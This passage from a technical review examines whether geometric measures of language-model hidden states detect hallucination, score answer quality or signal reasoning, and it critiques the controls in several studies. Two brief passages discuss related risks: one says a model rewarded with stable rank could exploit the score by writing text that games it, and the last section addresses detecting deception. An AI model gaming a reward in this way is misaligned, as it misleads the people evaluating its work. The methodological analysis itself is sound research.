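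The correlations were stronger on two tasks that Chakraborty and colleagues designed to match their measures. In one, models had to continue a pattern of symbols, and scores correlated at −0.79 with the participation ratio and −0.71 with effective rank. But the scoring ignored the order of the symbols, so "DDY" would get full marks when the right answer was "DYD". In the other, models had to resolve an ambiguous phrase. Accuracy correlated at −0.79 with the entropy floor, but the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 when they changed the text lengths.

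Scores on TruthfulQA, an independent test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of −0.80 with the entropy floor. After controlling for model size, the correlation weakened to −0.29 and was no longer significant.

Model rankings changed little when Chakraborty and colleagues used averages instead of extreme values. For effective rank, however, taking the minimum over text lengths instead of the maximum reversed the ranking. The researchers recommend using these profiles alongside benchmarks and comparing models only when they are measured by the same procedure.

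## Whether the measures reveal a model's state during a single response

Comparing answers from one model avoids confounding by training settings, because the same weights produced all of them. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error, quality and effort in the hidden states of individual responses. But answers still differ in length, wording and format, each of which can change a geometric measure by itself.

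### Spread across sampled answers

A model that knows the answer to a question should give much the same answer every time, while one that is guessing should vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, used this idea to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Their method samples ten answers to a question and keeps the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token. It subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, computes the dot products between all the answers, and adds 0.001 to the diagonal of the resulting ten-by-ten matrix. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of this matrix and $K = 10$,

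$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

If the answers are all alike, nine of the eigenvalues are close to 0.001 and the score is very low.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on two LLaMA models and one OPT model, using four question-answering datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (guessing gives 50%). On three of the datasets, EigenScore did better than token probability, output entropy and word overlap between the answers. Its largest gain over word overlap was 8.9 percentage points. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the best method was perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer.

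Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, replaced EigenScore with the singular-value version of effective rank, again using the middle-layer hidden state of the last token in each of ten sampled answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four datasets. Semantic entropy uses a separate model to group the sampled answers by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups.

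| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| EigenScore | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is false | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Token entropy, adjusted for length | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.637 |

Effective rank beats EigenScore by 0.002 to 0.006, which is too little to show that it is the better formula. Both clearly beat token entropy, and they match semantic entropy without using a second model.

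Wang and colleagues describe effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers. A small example shows that it isn't. Suppose that ten answer vectors have length 1, and that answers with different meanings are at right angles:

| Ten answers | Effective rank | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | −5.99 |
| Nine with one meaning, one with another | 1.75 | −5.31 |
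| Five with one meaning, five with another | 2.00 | −5.20 |
| One meaning, with a cosine of 0.99 between every pair | 2.77 | −3.83 |
| Ten different meanings | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Tiny differences in wording among paraphrases raise both scores more than an even split between two contradictory answers does. This happens because both scores are sensitive to small singular values, which also lets a long tail of them dominate RankMe. Grouping the answers by meaning and counting the groups would give 1 for the paraphrases and 2 for the even split.

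The way both studies mark answers could make this worse. They count an answer as correct if its word-sequence overlap with a reference answer meets a threshold of 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital is Paris" scores 0.4 and counts as a hallucination. A question that invites wordy answers may therefore produce both more variation between samples and more correct answers marked as false, which would make a measure of variation appear to measure error.

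A model can also repeat the same false answer ten times, which gives a low score. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such overconfident errors by clipping any coordinate of the second-to-last layer that falls in the top or bottom 0.2% of recent values. Wang and colleagues accept that errors in what a model has learned need other remedies. Neither paper's main comparison includes a probe trained on the hidden states of answers labelled right or wrong. A probe needs those labels, but it can score one answer without sampling nine more, so it is the obvious alternative for a developer with some labelled data.

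### Stable rank as a score for answers

Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, treat high spread within an answer as a good sign, although high spread across answers is supposed to be a bad one. They compute stable rank from the last-layer states of a response's tokens, without centring, and predict that people will prefer the response with the higher value. They tested this on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

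| Model | Stable rank | Model scores each response from 1 to 5 | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the response is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.0% | 38.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 56.4% | 58.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.0% | 37.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 83.7% | 78.0% |

Stable rank has the highest accuracy for every model, even though computing it doesn't involve asking the model to judge quality. Its advantage over direct scoring almost disappears in Qwen3-8B, probably because a more capable model can follow the scoring instructions.

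Tang and Yang's comparison of measures does not support their argument that good answers use more dimensions. Stable rank was correct on 84.0% of the pairs, compared with 61.9% for the number of directions needed for 95% of the variance and 54.5% for effective rank. If spread over many directions were what mattered, the other two measures should have worked too. Tang and Yang suggest that stable rank succeeds because it draws on the whole spectrum, but effective rank also does. Stable rank differs in that it depends only on the leading direction's share of the total.

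The leading direction of an uncentred hidden-state matrix is closely tied to what the tokens have in common. If all the hidden states have the same length, as they nearly do after the final normalisation, stable rank cannot exceed one divided by their average cosine similarity (counting each token's similarity with itself). For example, if the average is 0.4, stable rank is at most 2.5. A high stable rank therefore requires a low average similarity, which a varied vocabulary might produce as easily as good reasoning.

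The correlations with features of the text fit this simpler reading. Stable rank was higher in responses with fewer tokens (a rank correlation of −0.29), fewer sentences (−0.37) and a larger proportion of distinct words (0.24). The last correlation may itself come from length, because long texts repeat more words. Tang and Yang see these results as evidence that stable rank is higher for dense information than for padding. They also found that it was higher when successive sentences connected smoothly, but this correlation was no stronger than those with length. Their comparison of methods on RewardBench does not include the simple baseline of always choosing the shorter response.

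Accuracy was near 50% in early and middle layers and rose sharply at the end of the network. Massive activations could explain this if the matrix includes a token that has them, because stable rank in the middle layers would then be close to 1 for both good and bad responses.

A more practical test is to sample several answers to a problem and keep the one with the highest stable rank. With 16 samples, this gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an average accuracy of 41.0% on five science and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for an answer picked at random. In the other three models, the gain over random choice was between 2.9 and 6.7 percentage points. The average improvement over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, is 11.3 percentage points according to the abstract, but about 5 when calculated from the detailed results. Even so, a gain of this size in all four models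 suggests that stable rank contains some information about correctness. It would be useful to know whether it also beats choosing the most common answer, which needs no labels either.

### Stable rank as a reward

Tang and Yang then used stable rank as the reward in the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The model being trained writes eight answers to each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model processes each answer so that its stable rank can be computed. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

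The table compares this with other rewards. The last column is one of the four benchmarks that make up the mathematics average.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Separately trained reward model | 27.3% | 62.7% | 56.2% |
| Model's own score from 1 to 5 | 30.0% | 61.6% | 57.2% |
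| Low perplexity | 29.1% | 63.8% | 55.0% |
| Stable rank | 32.4% | 64.7% | 58.5% |

Rewarding stable rank gave the best averages, but most of the DeepSeek model's improvement did not depend on it. Every reward raised OlympiadBench accuracy by at least 11 points, and rewarding low perplexity brought the mathematics average within a point of the stable-rank result. Perhaps training on self-generated answers helps this model whatever the reward, for instance by teaching it to finish within the length limit. Training with random rewards would test this.

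For Qwen, more than half of the gain in the average comes from a 30-problem competition, where the model went from solving one problem (3.3%) to four (13.3%). The abstract also reports improvements of 10% on science and 19% on mathematics, but these compare stable rank with the separately trained reward model, which had made Qwen slightly worse. Compared with the original model, the relative gains are about 4% and 16%.

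Using a score as a reward trains a model to raise that score, whether or not its answers improve. Tang and Yang compute stable rank on a frozen copy of the model so that the trained model cannot raise it by changing its internal geometry, but the trained model can still learn to write text that scores well on the frozen copy. Judging by the correlations, such text might be short, with few repeated words and few connectives such as "then" or "moreover". Even a string of unrelated words might score well.

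The runs lasted only 300 or 400 steps, and the models improved on a test of open-ended conversation, so nothing suggests they had reached this point. A longer run with a weaker penalty would test this better. If stable rank kept rising while accuracy levelled off or fell, the model would be exploiting the score.

### Norm as a sign of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose activation norm as a measure of how intensively a model is reasoning. They started from sparse autoencoders, which break each hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the hidden state. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person could recognise, such as a topic or a type of phrase.

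They trained one autoencoder for each layer on hidden states from a question-answering benchmark. For each question, the model wrote one response that spelled out its reasoning and another that answered directly. They labeled the features whose average activation was highest in the reasoned responses relative to the direct ones "reasoning features".

In the Qwen3 models, the activation of the top five reasoning features and the average norm rose sharply in about the last quarter of the layers. The rank correlation between them across layers was 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models tested. But norm usually grows with depth in pre-norm models, so layer number might correlate with these features about as well. The norm in the last quarter of the layers also had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with the model's output entropy. This is more interesting because high output entropy marks points where several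 continuations are plausible.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training produces longer hidden states at important tokens because the model must separate the right next token clearly from the others. They take this argument from image classifiers, where a longer vector gives a more confident prediction. In a language model with a final RMSNorm, however, lengthening the last hidden state barely changes the prediction, so the argument does not directly explain why training would lengthen it.

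### What the bounds allow

To connect norm and reasoning mathematically, Zhang and colleagues compare the average hidden state of a response with reasoning, $\bar h_{\text{think}}$, and of one without, $\bar h_{\text{non}}$. Let $\Delta = \lVert \bar h_{\text{think}} \rVert^2 - \lVert \bar h_{\text{non}} \rVert^2$, let $\Delta z_i$ be the increase in the average activation of reasoning feature $i$, and let $\epsilon$ cover the autoencoder's errors. Their theorem states that

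$$c_1\sqrt{\Delta - \epsilon} \;\le\; \sum_i \Delta z_i \;\le\; c_2\sqrt{\Delta + \epsilon}$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

Inferring reasoning from a high norm requires the lower bound. The upper bound implies that strongly active reasoning features come with a longer average state, but it also allows a very long average state with no active reasoning features.

The lower bound depends on an assumption that nearly contains the conclusion. The proof splits $\bar h_{\text{think}}$ into a base, which is almost the same as $\bar h_{\text{non}}$, and a remainder it calls the "reasoning" component. If the two responses differ in length, vocabulary or tone, the effects of those differences count as reasoning too. A response that only imitated the style of reasoning would satisfy the theorem equally well.

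The lower bound also seems to give no guarantee at the error levels that Zhang and colleagues measured. The base had length 186.1, the reasoning component had length 116.9, and the cosine between them was 0.057, which makes $\Delta$ about 16,100. They report an average reconstruction error of 8.7%. If this is a share of each vector's length, the theorem's formula gives an $\epsilon$ of at least 16,800, and the left-hand side is the square root of a negative number. A more accurate autoencoder could fix this, but the constants are also a problem. The theorem's upper limit uses the number of features active at one token, while the last step of the proof uses the total number of reasoning features in both limits. With the 668 reasoning features they identified, the upper limit would be several hundred times the lower one.

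Finally, the theorem concerns the norm of an average over a whole response, so it does not apply to single tokens. But the methods that Zhang and colleagues build on it mostly depend on finding single tokens with a high norm.

### Shrinking and amplifying long hidden states

Interventions offer more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues shrank the hidden states of some tokens to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. They chose either tokens with unusually high norms or the same proportion of tokens at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B when they did this to 1% of tokens per layer.

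| Benchmark | Unchanged | High-norm tokens shrunk | Random tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.1% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 85.3% | 52.8% | 75.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 58.8% | 11.4% | 46.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 73.6% | 50.9% | 60.2% |

High-norm states clearly matter more to this model than random ones. But in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the gap between the two was only about one point on GSM8K and GPQA.

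But high-norm tokens can be important without being involved in reasoning. Any with massive activations would be important because models use those values as constants and fail without them. The random control also makes a smaller change, since a 90% cut removes 450 from a vector of length 500 but only 90 from one of length 100. Shortening a vector also lets the next block change its direction much more, because normalisation keeps that block's output almost unchanged while the vector it is added to is shorter. The experiment therefore tests the effect of overwriting a token's existing state with new updates, rather than the effect of reducing reasoning.

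Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve answers by intervening at tokens where the norm peaks. They count a norm as a peak if it exceeds the upper quartile of norms in the same response by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. One method runs the current layer again on the peak token. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 60.0% to 70.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but hardly changed it on GSM8K. Another method adds to the peak token's state the most similar high-norm state from earlier in the response, and it reached 66.7% on AIME. Choosing where to intervene by output entropy or token probability instead of norm gave 56.7%.

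The reported relative gain averages 4.5% across all methods and benchmarks. Running the same layer again at randomly chosen tokens would isolate the norm's contribution. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the gain comes from the extra computation, regardless of which tokens receive it.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, illustrate the value of such a control with a different intervention, which moves hidden states away from the average state for a trait such as sycophancy and filters the movement through a matrix fitted to the covariance of the states. Comparing the results with the unmodified model cannot show whether the matrix contributes anything, so they removed only the matrix. The text differed in 285 of 480 pairs of responses, but none of the twelve combinations of model and trait showed a clear change in how strongly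 the trait appeared.

The third method chooses among several complete answers by norm. In the main text, the score is the sum of the norms over all output tokens and the upper two thirds of the layers, so it tends to favour long answers. An answer with 2,000 tokens of average norm 100 would beat one with 1,500 tokens of average norm 120. The natural baseline for this score would be choosing the longest answer. The appendices describe two other versions, based on the height or frequency of peaks, and all three performed similarly. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 60.0% for an average answer to 66.7% for the chosen one.

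On other tasks, the methods made answers worse. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, fell from 28.8% to between 25.2% and 26.8%, and its TruthfulQA score also fell with all three methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods make the model overthink questions that only require recalling a fact. Even if a high norm indicates effort, it therefore does not indicate that an answer is true.

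### Controls for per-response measures

To control for length, researchers could compare responses with nearly the same number of tokens and report how well length alone predicts the outcome. Cutting every response to a fixed length is easier but can remove relevant text. When Tang and Yang cut responses from 512 tokens to 128, accuracy on code fell from 87.9% to 24.8%, far below chance. One possible reason is that many pairs were cut before their first difference, which left the two responses identical, and ties counted as errors.

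Token identity is a particular problem for norm. In a late layer of Qwen3-8B, the words with the highest norms included "if", "then", "so" and "but", which are common in written reasoning whatever the model is doing. A better test would compare the same word at similar positions in responses with and without reasoning. A measure that uses only the last token needs a different control, because a full stop at the end of only some answers could change their hidden states. Adding the same closing phrase to every answer would remove this difference.

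Studies should also report results with and without the first token and any others with massive activations. Tang and Yang used only response tokens on RewardBench, but they say the training reward covers all prompt and response tokens except padding. If the prompt is included, its start token and length can affect the reward.

Accuracy changed by at most 3 points across six prompt templates, but both responses in a pair had the same template. A harder test would score the same answer in two formats, such as a paragraph and a numbered list, and check that the difference in score is small compared with the difference between good and bad answers.

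A detector in use also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not test. Doubling the length of every hidden state raises EigenScore, so a threshold chosen for one model may fail on another. Effective rank is unaffected by this scaling, but both scores depend on how randomly the model samples its answers. Chen and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.5, while Wang and colleagues used 1.0, which produces more varied answers. Norm thresholds can also fail when applied to a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their relative threshold with a fixed one taken from another benchmark, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 70.0% to 23.3%. Researchers should choose a threshold on one model and dataset, then test it unchanged on others.

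The same applies to the choice of measure and layer. Four related measures across 36 layers give 144 possible scores, and the best of them on any one test will look better than it is. If 20 useless and independent measures each have a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one does is 64%. That chance would be lower for closely related measures because they are not independent. Testing the chosen score once on new data avoids the problem.

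These studies do not provide well-controlled evidence that any of the measures detects deception, refusal or a model's awareness of being tested. The closest result comes from RewardBench's safety pairs, some of which contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Selecting by stable rank gave the better response in 76.2% of the safety pairs with Qwen3-8B but only 43.9% with Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. Refusals are often short, so length could affect both figures.

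A fair test for deception would have one model answer the same questions honestly and dishonestly, with similar length and wording, and compare each measure with output entropy and a trained probe. If deception moves hidden states along a particular direction, the probe has an inherent advantage because it can learn that direction, while effective rank and norm do not depend on direction.
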